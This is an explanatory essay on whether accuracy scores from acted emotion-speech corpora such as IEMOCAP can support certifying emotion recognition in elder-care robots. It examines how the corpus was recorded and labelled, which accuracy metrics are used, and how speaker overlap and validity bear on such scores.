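# Acted-emotion recordings such as IEMOCAP as evidence for certifying emotion recognition in care robots

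## Emotion recognition in care robots and the argument from test accuracy

Affect recognition is the automatic assignment of an emotion label or rating to a person from their voice, face, words or body signals. Makers of care robots, which keep older, ill or disabled people company and watch over them, have begun to sell it as a feature. Speech emotion recognition, the branch that works from recorded speech, is older than these robots. Its researchers commonly test their systems on an acted corpus, which is a collection of recordings of performers portraying emotions, from a script or by improvising. The best known is IEMOCAP, which a team at the University of Southern California made with ten actors and published in 2008.

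A high score on IEMOCAP means that a system agreed with the labels that a few observers gave to the actors. A care robot has to do something different, such as recognize that an eighty-year-old widow, talking in her kitchen with the television on, is anxious this morning. Certification is a formal finding, by a maker or an independent body, that a product meets stated requirements for its intended use. A certifier who relied on the score would have to infer from the results on actors that the robot can recognize the widow's anxiety, and each assumption in that inference could be false.

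### What the makers claim

South Korean local governments give older people living alone a soft doll called Hyodol, which has the persona of a grandchild. Its maker, also called Hyodol, says about 14,500 are in use (Geo News, *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly*, 2026). The doll converses using ChatGPT and scripts that the company's head, Kim Ji-hee, based on interviews with older people. It also records users talking about their sleep, mood, meals and pain, and welfare workers receive the recordings if the user has agreed beforehand.

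Hyodol is vague about emotion. In *Warmth AIoT*, a page on its technology, the company promises care customised from the data that the doll gathers by living and talking with its owner, but gives no accuracy figure for recognising feelings. Elsewhere on its site, Hyodol lists a 2023 patent on sorting users by sound data and, under the heading of proven effects, studies reporting less depression, better adherence to medication and fewer suicidal thoughts. These outcomes don't show whether the doll can tell how anyone feels, because a doll could make its owner less lonely without detecting anything.

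The Chinese firm Zhejiang Fubao markets its KZ100 robot partly on its ability to recognise emotions. *机器人产业掘金“情绪经济”* (2026), an article in the Chinese economic daily 经济参考报, reports that the Guangxi region in southern China bought 35 of the robots for around 10,000 yuan each and put them in welfare homes and community care centres to provide company and psychological counselling. The article describes the robot as identifying anxiety and then talking the person through it, but gives no figure for how often it identifies anxiety correctly.

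UBTECH (2026), a robot maker in Shenzhen, announced at the launch of its U1 series that the robots' language model can recognise more than 20 fine-grained emotional states with an accuracy above 90%. The U1 robots are lifelike humanoids priced from 119,800 yuan. UBTECH lists elder care and psychological support among their uses and reported 13,361 orders on the day of the launch, though orders do not show how many robots are working in care homes. The announcement does not name a test set, list the emotional states, or give the language and age of the speakers. It also does not specify whether the speakers were acting, or whether the figure refers to voices, faces, words or some mixture. 经济参考报 published the same figure in July, and Li, Chen and Yu (2026) repeated it in August in *How large is China's companion robot market?* for the Global Times. Neither article names a test set.

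A team at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China has built Kangbao, a 1.2-metre-tall robot for care facilities. The team says it recognises 13 states, including happiness, tiredness and anxiety, with over 92% accuracy. Xinhua's *New companion robot brings emotion recognition to elderly care in China* (2026) reported the figure without identifying a test set, just before trials with older users were due to start. The figure therefore probably did not come from a trial in care facilities.

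So nobody outside these companies and laboratories, which may have private recordings of real users, can tell whether the advertised numbers come from IEMOCAP or any other acted corpus. The argument from test accuracy is therefore a reconstruction of the best case a maker could make publicly, using the kind of benchmark result that outsiders can inspect.

*机器人，离服务“一老一小”还有多远* (潘 and 赵, 2026), a report from the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing, cites several developers who say that current robots cannot look after older people who can no longer care for themselves. The robots mostly monitor people and give reminders, so the emotions they infer mainly affect what they say next and what a human carer is told.

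### From microphone or camera to response

All of these systems work in roughly the same stages. First, a sensor captures a signal. The U1, for example, has microphones, cameras in its eyes and sensors in its chest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese Company Rolls Out Hyper-Realistic Humanoid Robots for Companionship* (2026). Software then cuts the stream into pieces, such as one spoken turn or a few seconds of video, discards those with no speech or no face, and converts the rest into numbers. For a voice, these may describe pitch, loudness, pace and pauses, or they may come from a neural network that has learned its own description of sound. For a face, they describe the position and movement of features. For words, a speech recogniser first produces a transcript.

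A classifier turns the numbers into a score for each available label. Suppose it gives 0.41 to sadness, 0.38 to neutral and 0.21 to anger. The usual rule picks the highest score, so the output is "sad", and later parts of the system receive only that word, with no indication that neutral scored almost as high. A designer can instead set a threshold and let the robot act only when the highest score is above it.

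The last step is the response, which can be a remark. Some developers train a robot specifically for this step. The panda-shaped An'an learns to understand and respond to emotions from a dataset of empathetic dialogue, according to *‘Cyber panda’ to offer emotional support* (2026), a page by XJTLU, the Chinese university that helped develop it. Li and colleagues describe how a small UBTECH robot called Wukong, at the Shenzhen Nursing Home, followed a resident's story from her youth with a short summary of her feelings and some words of comfort. The response can also be an entry in a file, or a message to a relative or a welfare worker. Semafor's *ChatGPT-powered dolls are becoming caregivers in South Korea* (2025) describes Hyodol as a first line of defence for carers who cannot be with every client all day. An error in such an entry or message does more harm than one in a chat about old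 times, because the carer may use it to decide whom to visit.

Hyodol is the only robot of the group whose processing has been publicly documented in some detail, in *Detection of depression risk among older adults using home-deployed socially assistive robots* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Twice a day the doll asks its user about mood, pain, sleep, meals and medication. A speech recogniser transcribes the answer, and a GPT-family language model classifies the transcript as positive, neutral or negative. The classification is "zero-shot", meaning that the model was not trained on labelled examples of this task. The model receives only the words, even if a user says "I'm fine" in a flat, slow voice after a long pause. Jung and colleagues list pitch, articulation and pause length among the features that a later version might use.

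Transcription adds errors of its own. Lee, Baek and Park (2026), in *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups*, collected 13,403 stretches of conversation between the Hyodol doll and twelve people over 249 days. Because home recordings contain noise and the speech recogniser gets words wrong, a researcher corrected every transcript by hand against the original audio, and a colleague checked a random sample. This is good practice for a study, but in everyday use the uncorrected transcript goes straight to the next stage.

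### Acted, elicited and spontaneous recordings

To train or test a classifier, developers need recordings in which the emotion is already known. These recordings differ in how the emotion was produced. In an acted corpus, performers portray it. For elicited expression, a researcher tries to provoke it in people who are not acting, for example by showing them a sad film or giving them an unsolvable task. Spontaneous expression arises in a person's own life and is not produced for a recording.

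The Hyodol conversations were close to spontaneous. Lee and colleagues set no scripted tasks or minimum amount of use, and participants talked to the doll when they felt like it. But the participants knew they were being recorded. The researchers also picked the most engaged users, all able to speak with the doll unaided, which excludes many nursing home residents.

Researchers have sensible reasons to use actors. They can ask for equal amounts of anger and joy, whereas a month of recording in somebody's kitchen may yield hours of neutral talk and two angry sentences. The sound is clean, the performers have consented, and nobody has to provoke real grief. Researchers can also compare the labels with the emotion the actor intended, but for a spontaneous sigh they have to ask the person, ask observers, or guess. It is an open question how much this control makes the recordings less like ordinary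 life.

Recordings also differ in how their emotions are labelled. A discrete label is a single emotion word, such as anger or sadness, assigned to a clip. Clips can instead be rated on valence (how pleasant the state is) and activation (how aroused the person is). Quiet contentment and elation are both pleasant but differ in activation. Fear and rage are close together on both scales, which is one reason some researchers keep the words. Other schemes score several moods at once, so a person can be recorded as both somewhat anxious and somewhat cheerful. A Japanese project presented by JST, the country's science and technology agency, estimated scores for depressive mood, anxiety, positive mood and negative mood from the physical activity of more than 300 people in daily life. The estimates were off by about 0.2 on average on a normalised scale.

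A recogniser's answers can be checked against felt emotion, which is what the person experiences, or perceived emotion, which is what observers judge the person to be expressing. Researchers usually study felt emotion through self-report. A recogniser trained on observers' labels learns to predict perceived emotion.

### What "accuracy" can mean

A confusion matrix shows how a classifier labeled each kind of clip. The one below is invented and describes 100 clips from a day with a care robot, most of them neutral.

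| Correct label | Output "neutral" | Output "sad" | Output "angry" | Clips | Correct within class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 76 | 2 | 2 | 80 | 95% |
| Sad | 8 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 25% |
| Angry | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 50% |

Weighted accuracy is the share of all clips that the classifier got right, which is (76 + 3 + 4) / 100, or 83%. Unweighted accuracy is the share correct within each class, averaged over the classes, which is (95 + 25 + 50) / 3, or about 57%. "Weighted" means that each class counts in proportion to its size, so the large neutral class dominates, while "unweighted" means that the twelve sad clips count as much as the eighty neutral ones. The robot's weighted accuracy is 83% even though it misses nine of the twelve sad clips.

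The same classifier's weighted accuracy also varies with the mix of clips. For a bereaved user who is sad half the time and neutral the other half, the same rates give (95 + 25) / 2 = 60%. A program that always answered "neutral" would reach 90% weighted accuracy on any test set with 90% neutral clips. A figure above 90% for more than 20 states could therefore be a remarkable achievement or mean very little, depending on how the test clips were distributed, which UBTECH has not disclosed.

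Jung and colleagues report a real confusion matrix, though for depression risk and not for emotion. They trained a model on 170 Hyodol users from 2024, with seven inputs that included the share of positive answers, the number of free conversations, regular meals and how often the user patted the doll. They then tested it on 45 other users from 2025, whose condition they had established by questionnaire and, where that raised a concern, by clinical video interview. The model flagged 31 of the 33 people with symptoms but cleared only 3 of the 12 without. It was therefore right for 34 of the 45 users, an accuracy of 75.6%, while the average of its accuracies for the two groups was 59.5%. Flagging every user would have scored 73.3% and 50%. The model does better than that, but by much less than a reader might expect from the 75.6% figure without knowing that 33 of the 45 users had symptoms. Jung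 and colleagues acknowledge the false alarms and propose that a flag should lead to a phone call or a short questionnaire, not a direct referral. The model is not yet part of the doll.

For anyone who has to respond to alarms, the more useful number is the positive predictive value, the share of a system's alarms that are correct. In the invented matrix, the robot reports sadness five times and is right three times, so the value is 60%. In the Hyodol test it was 31 out of 40, about 78%, partly because nearly three quarters of those tested had symptoms. In the 2024 group, only 48 of 170 did. If the model correctly identified people with and without symptoms at the same rates in a population like that one, about a third of its alarms would be correct. When the target was diagnosed depression needing referral, the value in the actual test was 9 out of 37.

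Agreement between human labellers needs a measure of its own, because two people who label at random will sometimes coincide. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this among several labellers:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa measures how much labellers agree beyond chance, where 0 is the chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. If labellers agree on 70% of comparisons and chance alone would give 40%, kappa is (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5. Kappa matters to the accuracy score because the system is scored against these labels, and kappa shows how consistently people assigned them.

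Ratings of valence and activation call for a different comparison, since "correct" and "incorrect" do not apply to a 3 where the key has a 4. The standard choice is the concordance correlation coefficient, or CCC, which measures agreement between two sets of ratings in both ordering and value:

CCC = 2·cov(x, y) / (var(x) + var(y) + (mean(x) − mean(y))²)

If observers rate three clips 2, 3 and 4 for pleasantness and a robot rates them 3, 4 and 5, the ordinary correlation is 1, but the CCC is 0.57 because the robot rates every clip one point too high. A constant error like this would matter a good deal in a device meant to detect low mood.

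These numbers are informative only if the test is speaker-independent, meaning that no speaker in the test data appears in the training data. Otherwise a system can score higher because it was trained on the same voices, and its score will not carry over to new speakers. Jung and colleagues met the equivalent condition by testing on new users from a later year. When there are only a few actors, researchers usually train on all speakers but one, or all but one pair, test on those left out, and repeat until every speaker has been left out.

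### Validity belongs to a use

Validity for a use is the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation and use of a test score, so whether IEMOCAP is a valid test depends on how scores on it are interpreted and used. Psychologists who study testing stopped asking whether a test is valid in itself decades ago. In his 1989 chapter *Validity*, Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service argued that validity is a judgement about how well evidence and theory support the inferences people draw from scores and the actions they take on them. For example, the same eye chart can be good grounds for prescribing reading glasses and poor grounds for licensing a night-time lorry driver.

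Messick described two ways a test score can mislead, and both apply to emotion recognition. The test may leave out part of what it is supposed to cover, as when a benchmark for distress includes shouting and sobbing but not quiet withdrawal. The score may also reflect something irrelevant, such as an actor's habits of delivery or the wording of a script, if the classifier relies on these to identify emotions.

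Michael Kane turned this into a procedure, described most fully in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). Anyone who wants to use a score first writes down the chain of reasoning from the performance to the decision, which Kane calls the interpretation and use argument. The chain typically runs from the performance to a score, then to the expected score on similar tasks, then to behaviour outside the test, and finally to a decision. The user then tests each link, the doubtful ones most rigorously. Writing down the chain exposes assumptions that would otherwise go unchecked. Bigger claims need more evidence under Kane's approach, so a maker who says only "this system reproduces listeners' labels for acted English speech" has little left to prove.

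Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought these ideas into computing with *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). Many things that software purports to measure, such as a person's risk of reoffending or the quality of a teacher, cannot be observed directly. Developers infer them from observable data, using a model that relies on many assumptions, and Jacobs and Wallach traced many harms to the gap between the concept and its stand-in. Sadness is one such concept, and a label that observers agreed on after watching a clip is a stand-in for it.

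Researchers have since made the same criticism of AI benchmarks in general. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurrent weaknesses in the definitions of what was being measured, the choice of tasks and the scoring, and only about 16% of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. In *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues proposed starting with the claim someone wants to make and working back to the evidence it would require. "This robot recognises how its user feels" is a claim about an ability in the world, so it requires a good deal more evidence than a claim about a test score, which needs little beyond the test itself.

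### The argument in six premises

Written out in Kane's manner, the case for certifying a care robot on its accuracy with acted recordings runs as follows.

1. The score predicts performance on new speakers of the same kind.
2. Acted expression is close enough to spontaneous expression.
3. The labels track what people feel.
4. The label set fits the states that matter.
5. The users and setting resemble the speakers and studio.
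6. The errors are tolerable for what the robot then does.

Conclusion: the robot may be certified.

Premise 1 changes only the actor, keeping the instructions the same and the studio similar. It is the only premise that an accuracy score directly tests, and only if the test was speaker-independent. Premise 2 extends the claim from acted to spontaneous emotion. Someone could accept premise 2 and still reject premise 3, because observers might read spontaneous faces and voices just as they read acted ones and be wrong about the feeling in both cases.

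Premise 4 concerns the set of emotion labels. The KZ100's selling point is detecting anxiety, and one of Kangbao's 13 states is tiredness. Neither is an IEMOCAP emotion category, and most studies that use the corpus keep only four classes: anger, happiness, sadness and neutral. A system can sort every clip correctly into those four classes and still have no output for anxiety or tiredness.

Premise 5 concerns speakers and settings. The Hyodol users whom Jung and colleagues studied were 80.6 years old on average and lived in rural South Korea, mostly alone, whereas the IEMOCAP actors performed in English in a laboratory. Whether these differences matter is an empirical question, and the voices might have enough in common that they don't. Premise 6 concerns the consequences of errors, and the same classifier can satisfy it in one robot and fail it in another. A wrong guess does little harm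 if it leads to an unneeded kind word, but a wrong "neutral" may do more if it leads a welfare worker to skip a visit.

The conclusion depends on all six premises. If each had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all of them hold would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Independence is a simplification, since a recogniser that copes with spontaneous speech may well cope better with older people's voices too, but the calculation shows that six individually plausible premises can have little more than an even chance of all being true. A maker who tests the robot on the people who will live with it, in the rooms where they live, no longer needs premises 2 and 5.

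One can defend the argument without claiming that any premise is exactly true. Premises 2 to 5 are matters of degree ("close enough", "resemble"), and how close is close enough depends on premise 6. A loose resemblance between actors and residents is enough if the robot only chooses between two songs, but it may be far too loose if the robot's output decides which of forty residents a night nurse checks on. Someone reading a certificate that does not state the use cannot tell which case applies.

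## How IEMOCAP was recorded and labelled

IEMOCAP stands for "interactive emotional dyadic motion capture" ("dyadic" means that the performers worked in pairs). Carlos Busso, Shrikanth Narayanan and their colleagues created it to study how speech, facial movement and gesture fit together when someone expresses an emotion. They also hoped it would help researchers train emotion classifiers. Their previous corpus contained only one actress reading isolated sentences. The new one took them about 20 months to design, record and process, according to *IEMOCAP* (Busso, Bulut and colleagues, 2008). The University of Southern California's web page for the corpus, *The Interactive Emotional Dyadic Motion Capture (IEMOCAP) Database*, lists "acted" among its keywords and includes emotion-sensitive interfaces in its stated scope. A robot maker who trains a system on IEMOCAP is therefore using it much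 as its designers intended.

### Five pairs of actors

The researchers held auditions and picked seven professional actors and three senior drama students, five women and five men. Each woman worked with one of the men in a session of about six hours.

For the scripted part, the researchers read more than a hundred ten-minute plays. Under the supervision of a theatre professional, they chose three that conveyed happiness, anger, sadness, frustration and a neutral state. The actors memorised the plays and rehearsed them under a director, whose job included preventing exaggeration and caricature.

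The actors also improvised eight scenarios, which the researchers based on situations that people in an earlier study had remembered as emotional. In one, an airline has lost a passenger's bag, which cost over $150, and will pay only $50. One actor plays the passenger, described in the scenario as furious, and the other plays an employee who stays neutral and tries to calm things down. Other scenarios involve a spouse leaving for military service abroad, a man or woman who has looked for work for three years, and a friend's death from cancer. The friend's death is probably the closest to what a care robot would encounter. For every scenario, the researchers decided beforehand which emotion each actor should show.

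During a recording, one of the two actors wore 53 small markers on the face and eight more on a headband, the wrists and the hands. Eight cameras about a metre away tracked the markers. The actors sat roughly three metres apart, with a studio microphone pointed at each. The researchers then moved the markers to the other actor and recorded the material again. The actors reported that the markers were comfortable and did not stop them from speaking naturally.

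The team then cut the dialogues into turns, stretches in which one actor is speaking, and left out brief listening noises such as "mmhh". This gave about 12 hours of material in 10,039 turns, 5,255 from the plays and 4,784 from the improvisations. An average turn lasts 4.5 seconds and has 11 words, close to the averages for ordinary telephone conversations. Busso and colleagues call the improvised sessions "spontaneous", a word that readers of later studies can easily misunderstand, because the actors were still playing a part even though they invented their lines.

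### What the raters did

In most earlier acted corpora, the label on a clip was the emotion that the researchers had asked the actor to express. Busso and colleagues took their labels from observers instead, because an actor may fail to produce the requested emotion and viewers may see a different one.

Six students at the university, all fluent in English, labelled the recordings, and three of them judged each turn. They watched the turns in order, with picture and sound, so they knew what had happened earlier in the conversation. They could choose one or more of anger, sadness, happiness, disgust, fear, surprise, frustration, excitement, neutral and "other". A turn received a label only if one category had more votes than any other, so at least two of the three students had to choose it.

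The table shows five turns from an improvised scene in which a woman tells a friend that she is getting married. The last column shows the result of the voting rule.

| Words spoken | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm so excited." | excited | excited | excited | excited |
| "That is great. You look radiant." | happy | happy | excited | happy |
| "No. Let me see." | happy | surprised | surprised | surprised |
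| "Oh, no way." | happy | surprised | excited | none |
| "He proposed. He proposed." | excited | happy | happy and excited | none |

The turn in which she breaks the news is clearly positive, but it gets no label because happiness and excitement tied at two votes each and neither had a majority.

Two other raters scored the turns from 1 to 5 for valence, activation and dominance (how weak or strong the speaker seems), using rows of cartoon figures instead of words. Both gave the proposal turn a 5 for valence. Across the corpus, their valence ratings were fairly consistent. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely raters' scores rise and fall together and has a maximum of 1, was 0.81 for valence and about 0.61 for activation and dominance.

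All of these raters could see the actors' faces and had followed the conversation. A speech emotion recogniser that receives only the audio of one turn has much less information, but researchers still score it against the raters' labels.

### How far the raters agreed

A majority of raters agreed on a label for 74.6% of the turns, leaving about 2,550 without one. They reached a majority on 66.9% of the turns in the plays and 83.1% in the improvisations. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.27 over the whole corpus and 0.40 over the turns that had a majority label. Busso and colleagues describe these levels as fair to moderate and consistent with earlier studies of similar tasks.

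Converting kappa to a percentage of agreement requires knowing how often the raters would agree by chance. The published mix of majority labels suggests around 20%. As a rough estimate, a kappa of 0.27 then means that two raters of the same turn chose the same label about 42% of the time (0.20 + 0.27 × 0.80).

The kappa of 0.40 is higher partly because it excludes the turns on which the raters disagreed most. Kappa would have been 1 if all three had agreed on every remaining turn, so many of the labels must rest on two votes against one. Three different students would probably have labelled some of those turns differently, which would have changed the score of any recogniser tested against the labels.

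Some of the disagreement was between similar emotions. When the majority label was happiness, 18% of the individual votes were for excitement, and when it was anger, 17% were for frustration. When Busso and colleagues merged happiness with excitement and put fear, disgust and surprise into "other", kappa rose to 0.35 for all turns and 0.48 for those with a majority label. The fine distinctions therefore explain some of the disagreement but not most of it. Fear and disgust each make up less than 1% of the labelled turns.

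Raters agreed more on the improvised scenes, which were easier to label because the emotion in them was rated as more intense. The improvised scenes were also more lifelike in some ways. In *Scripted dialogs versus improvisation*, Busso and Narayanan (2008) found hesitations, repetitions and similar features in 44% of improvised turns and 30% of scripted ones, and the actors talked over each other about as much as people do in small meetings. But the plays move gradually from one emotion to another and contain more ambiguous turns, which Busso and Narayanan thought might better represent real life. They could not say which method came closer to it. High agreement may therefore mean only that the emotion was strong and obvious, and a researcher who discards the turns without a majority label makes the test easier and possibly less realistic. Most studies discard even more turns by keeping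 only four emotion categories.

Six raters is also very few. For *MSP-IMPROV*, a later acted corpus, Busso, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2017) recruited raters online, at least five for each turn. *More Similar than Dissimilar* (2025), a study of how to model individual raters, counts 1,496 raters for that corpus. In IEMOCAP, one student's habits, such as readily calling irritation "frustration", can affect thousands of labels, and a recogniser can learn those habits. Six of the actors also rated their own improvised turns, and their answers often differed from the students' majority label.

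### The designers' case for actors

By 2008 many researchers had turned against acted corpora. In *Recording audio-visual emotional databases from actors*, Busso and Narayanan reply that the problem may be how researchers had used actors. In many earlier corpora, untrained or inexperienced people read isolated sentences, with no story and nobody to respond to. Trained actors do not normally work like that, so it is unsurprising that the results were artificial. Busso and Narayanan recommend experienced actors, rehearsal, and scenes with a partner that last long enough for an emotion to develop from the situation. IEMOCAP's dialogues average about five minutes.

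The other reasons for using actors are practical. Actors give researchers control, spare volunteers real distress, and make recordings that a laboratory can share. Copyright prevents researchers from passing on television recordings, and privacy restricts the sharing of recordings from people's lives. Privacy is a particular concern in care, since a laboratory could hardly share recordings of a confused resident crying in her room.

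Busso and Narayanan also cite a 1998 experiment in which people trying to tell real from simulated amusement were right only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But one experiment on amusement is weak evidence about grief or fear.

Busso and Narayanan concede that recognisers built on acted data perform significantly worse in real-life applications, where people show blends of emotions, and Busso and colleagues say the same in the paper introducing IEMOCAP. Both were describing earlier acted corpora, and IEMOCAP was an attempt to narrow the gap. But neither paper tests whether it did, for example by training a recogniser on IEMOCAP and trying it on people who were not acting. Busso and colleagues judge the corpus "closer to natural" than its predecessors because of how it was recorded and the results they obtained, but they accept that it would count only as semi-natural under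 an existing classification, because actors may exaggerate. Busso and Narayanan write that the connection with non-acted situations "still needs to be clearly established". They also left for later work the methods associated with the Russian director Stanislavsky, in which actors try to feel what their characters feel.

Nine years later, in the MSP-IMPROV paper, Busso and colleagues still defended the use of actors, but more narrowly. They report other researchers' view that accuracy on acted recordings does not represent accuracy in real applications, and they argue that acted corpora complement natural ones. For example, a well-known German corpus taken from a television talk show contains mostly negative emotions, while actors can supply an even mixture. Busso and colleagues add that people often hide what they feel in real life, so a natural recording may not show the true emotion. This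 is a fair point against treating natural recordings as a perfect standard, but it gives a certifier no reason to rely on acted recordings alone.

### Set sentences in prescribed emotions

IEMOCAP looks better beside the other popular acted corpora, in which performers speak fixed sentences in emotions chosen for them.

EMO-DB is a German corpus of ten actors speaking ten everyday sentences in an echo-free chamber, in six emotions and a neutral voice. In *A database of German emotional speech*, Burkhardt, Paeschke and colleagues (2005) had listeners judge about 800 recordings. They selected recordings for detailed phonetic labelling if more than 80% of listeners recognised the emotion and more than 60% found the recording natural. They had made the corpus to study the acoustics of emotional speech, but most of its users have worked in machine learning, and for two decades those users had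 only the clips that listeners recognised easily.

In *EmoDB 2.0*, Burkhardt, Schrüfer and colleagues (2025) released the 281 ambiguous clips left out of the original distribution, including almost half of the sad clips. They trained a classifier on clear clips from six of the actors and tested it on the other four. Its unweighted accuracy was 89% on clear clips and 83% when the ambiguous ones were added. Other recognisers had already reached near-perfect scores on the original selection.

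RAVDESS, a Canadian corpus, has 24 actors, the oldest aged 33, but only two sentences, one of which is "Kids are talking by the door". The actors performed them in eight states, including calm and neutral, and performed every state except neutral at two intensities. Livingstone and Russo (2018), in *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)*, told the actors to bring on the emotion before speaking, using whatever technique they had learned, and gave them as long as they needed. This was more than IEMOCAP's actors were asked to do, but each RAVDESS actor then had to deliver the line after a four-beat countdown on a screen.

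CREMA-D covers a wider range of ages. *Crowd Sourced Emotional Multimodal Actors Dataset (CREMA-D)*, by Cao, Cooper and colleagues, describes recordings of 91 actors aged 20 to 74 speaking 12 sentences in six emotional states. *Utterance Level Feature Aggregation with Deep Metric Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition*, which tests a classifier on the corpus, reports that people who heard only the sound recognised the intended emotion 40.9% of the time. Random guessing would give about 17%. A recogniser that scores 80% on such clips matches the instructions given to the actors far better than human listeners do, so it seems odd to treat that score as a measure of emotion recognition.

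### Who uses the corpus, and for what

In *Unrequited Emotions*, Wong, Talat and colleagues (2026) examined how well researchers' data fit their stated purposes. They searched for papers on speech emotion recognition, narrowed the results to 959 from established venues, drew a random sample and kept the 88 that were on the subject. IEMOCAP appeared in 36 of these (about 41%), EMO-DB in 17% and RAVDESS in 9%. Given the sample size, IEMOCAP's true share could plausibly be from about 30% to 50%, but IEMOCAP was well ahead of any other corpus.

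For every kind of motivation that Wong and colleagues recorded, from call centres to education, at least one paper used IEMOCAP. Sixteen papers gave healthcare as a motivation, almost always mental health. Three of them used only data their authors collected for the purpose, and two used SUSAS, a corpus of speech under simulated and actual stress. The other 11 evaluated their systems almost entirely on acted speech. Sixteen is a small number, and these are research papers, not products for care homes, but a maker who looked to them for evidence about patients would find mostly tests on acted speech.

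Wong and colleagues' main reply is that nobody expects research and deployment to be identical, and that readers can compare results directly if every laboratory tests on the same recordings. Shared tests have usually sped up progress. Burkhardt and colleagues defend EMO-DB similarly. They grant that acted emotions are not really comparable to real ones, but value the recordings for their clear expressions, which suit comparisons between methods.

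I think this reply succeeds for research.

A laboratory has to run a new method and an old one on the same clips to find out whether the new one is better. But a ranking of methods on IEMOCAP does not show how often a particular robot correctly recognises its users' emotions, which a certifier has to know.

Shared benchmarks no longer have to use acted speech. *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition on spontaneous speech that Busso helped to organise, with a speaker-independent test and a record number of entrants. *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (2025) presents 409 hours of labelled speech from more than 3,641 people, collected over ten years and based partly on a protocol that Busso helped to devise. Podcast speakers know that they have an audience, so their speech may still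 differ from what a resident says in her own room.

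## What an accuracy score on IEMOCAP measures

Premise 1, that the score predicts performance on other actors in a similar studio, is the least demanding of the six, and a speaker-independent test should show whether it is true. But a published accuracy on IEMOCAP can be hard to interpret even for this purpose, because researchers divide the corpus in different ways, some train and test on the same actors, and few test on plays they left out of training.

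### From 10,039 turns to 5,531

The usual test uses little more than half of the corpus. Researchers first discard the turns on which the raters reached no majority, which leaves 7,532 turns, according to *Estimating the Uncertainty in Emotion Class Labels with Utterance-Specific Dirichlet Priors* (2022). They then keep only the turns labelled neutral, angry, sad, happy or excited, and count the excited turns as happy. Antoniou, Katsamanis and colleagues (2023), in *Designing and Evaluating Speech Emotion Recognition Systems*, call this the most prevalent setting in the literature. The resulting set has 5,531 turns: 1,708 neutral, 1,636 happy, 1,103 angry and 1,084 sad.

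The second step throws away about 2,000 turns that had a clear label. Most of these must be frustrated turns, since frustration is about three times as common in the corpus as happiness, according to *Deep Emotion Recognition in Textual Conversations* (2022). *M4SER* (2025) counts 1,041 excited turns and 595 happy ones, so the merged "happy" class consists mainly of excitement. A recogniser could do well on that class without recognising quiet contentment very well.

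A program that always answered "neutral" would have a weighted accuracy of 31% on this subset and an unweighted accuracy of 25%, so a system that scores 80% has learned a good deal. But 80% of the subset's 5,531 turns is about 4,425, or 44% of all the turns the actors recorded. The raters either reached no majority on the discarded turns or agreed on a label outside the four.

In the doctoral dissertation *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition*, Chou (2024) objects to discarding any turns from the test, because a system in use has no raters to tell it which turns are clear enough to judge. Chou proposes keeping every turn and scoring the system against the distribution of the raters' votes, so that two votes for sadness and one for anger count as a mixture. In Chou's experiments on four English corpora under various test conditions, systems trained on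 all the turns outperformed systems trained only on turns with an agreed label. The ambiguous turns therefore seem to contain useful information.

Even papers that report results on "four-class IEMOCAP" do not always use the same four classes. *Centering Emotion Hotspots* (2025) describes a version that merges sadness with frustration. Other researchers use the excited turns in place of the happy ones, or test only on the improvised scenes, which are easier. Zhu and Li's 2022 model had a weighted accuracy of 81.18% on the improvised scenes, 71.44% on the plays and 73.70% on both, all without the happy turns.

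Antoniou and colleagues retrained Zhu and Li's model under a common protocol that merged happiness and excitement and held out one speaker at a time. Its score fell from 73.70% to 63.82%. They attribute the drop to the happy turns that Zhu and Li had left out. But Zhu and Li had also split the turns at random, so their model was trained on speech from the test speakers. The retraining changed both the emotion classes and the split, and either change could account for most of the ten-point drop.

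### The same voices in training and test

The clearest evidence on speaker overlap comes from HuBERT, a neural network that learns to represent speech from large amounts of unlabelled audio. Wang, Boumadane and Heba adapted it to emotion recognition in 2021. Antoniou and colleagues list its weighted accuracy as 79.58% when the same actors appear in training and test, and 73.01% when they do not. The accuracy of a similar network, wav2vec 2.0, drops from 77.47% to 70.99%. About six and a half points of the higher scores therefore depended on training with the same actors' voices, and a care robot will not have been trained on a new resident's voice. Of the 26 results that Antoniou and colleagues tabulate, 12 came from tests with overlapping speakers.

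The advantage arises because people's ordinary voices differ. One actor's neutral voice may be as loud and high-pitched as another's angry one. A system trained on thirty angry turns from an actor can compare that actor's next turn with those, but for a new speaker it has to rely on what angry voices have in common.

The loss can be much larger than in HuBERT's case. Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, retrained seven published models on three smaller acted corpora, with and without speaker overlap, and found that accuracy was 6.9 to 63.1 points lower without it. The largest drop, from 88% to 25%, was on a corpus of four men. That figure overstates the effect of familiar voices, because holding out one of four speakers leaves at most three to learn from. The original tests for some models had also put altered copies of the same recordings in both the training and test sets,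 and Baah-Mensah and Owusu removed that flaw along with the overlap. The smallest drop was for a model built on wav2vec 2.0, which suggests that networks trained on a lot of other speech depend less on speaker overlap.

### How many results can anyone repeat?

Wu, Chou and colleagues (2024) write in *EMO-SUPERB* that 80.77% of papers on speech emotion recognition have results that cannot be reproduced. Chou gives the same figure for papers that use IEMOCAP. Both credit it to Antoniou and colleagues, so it is a single finding.

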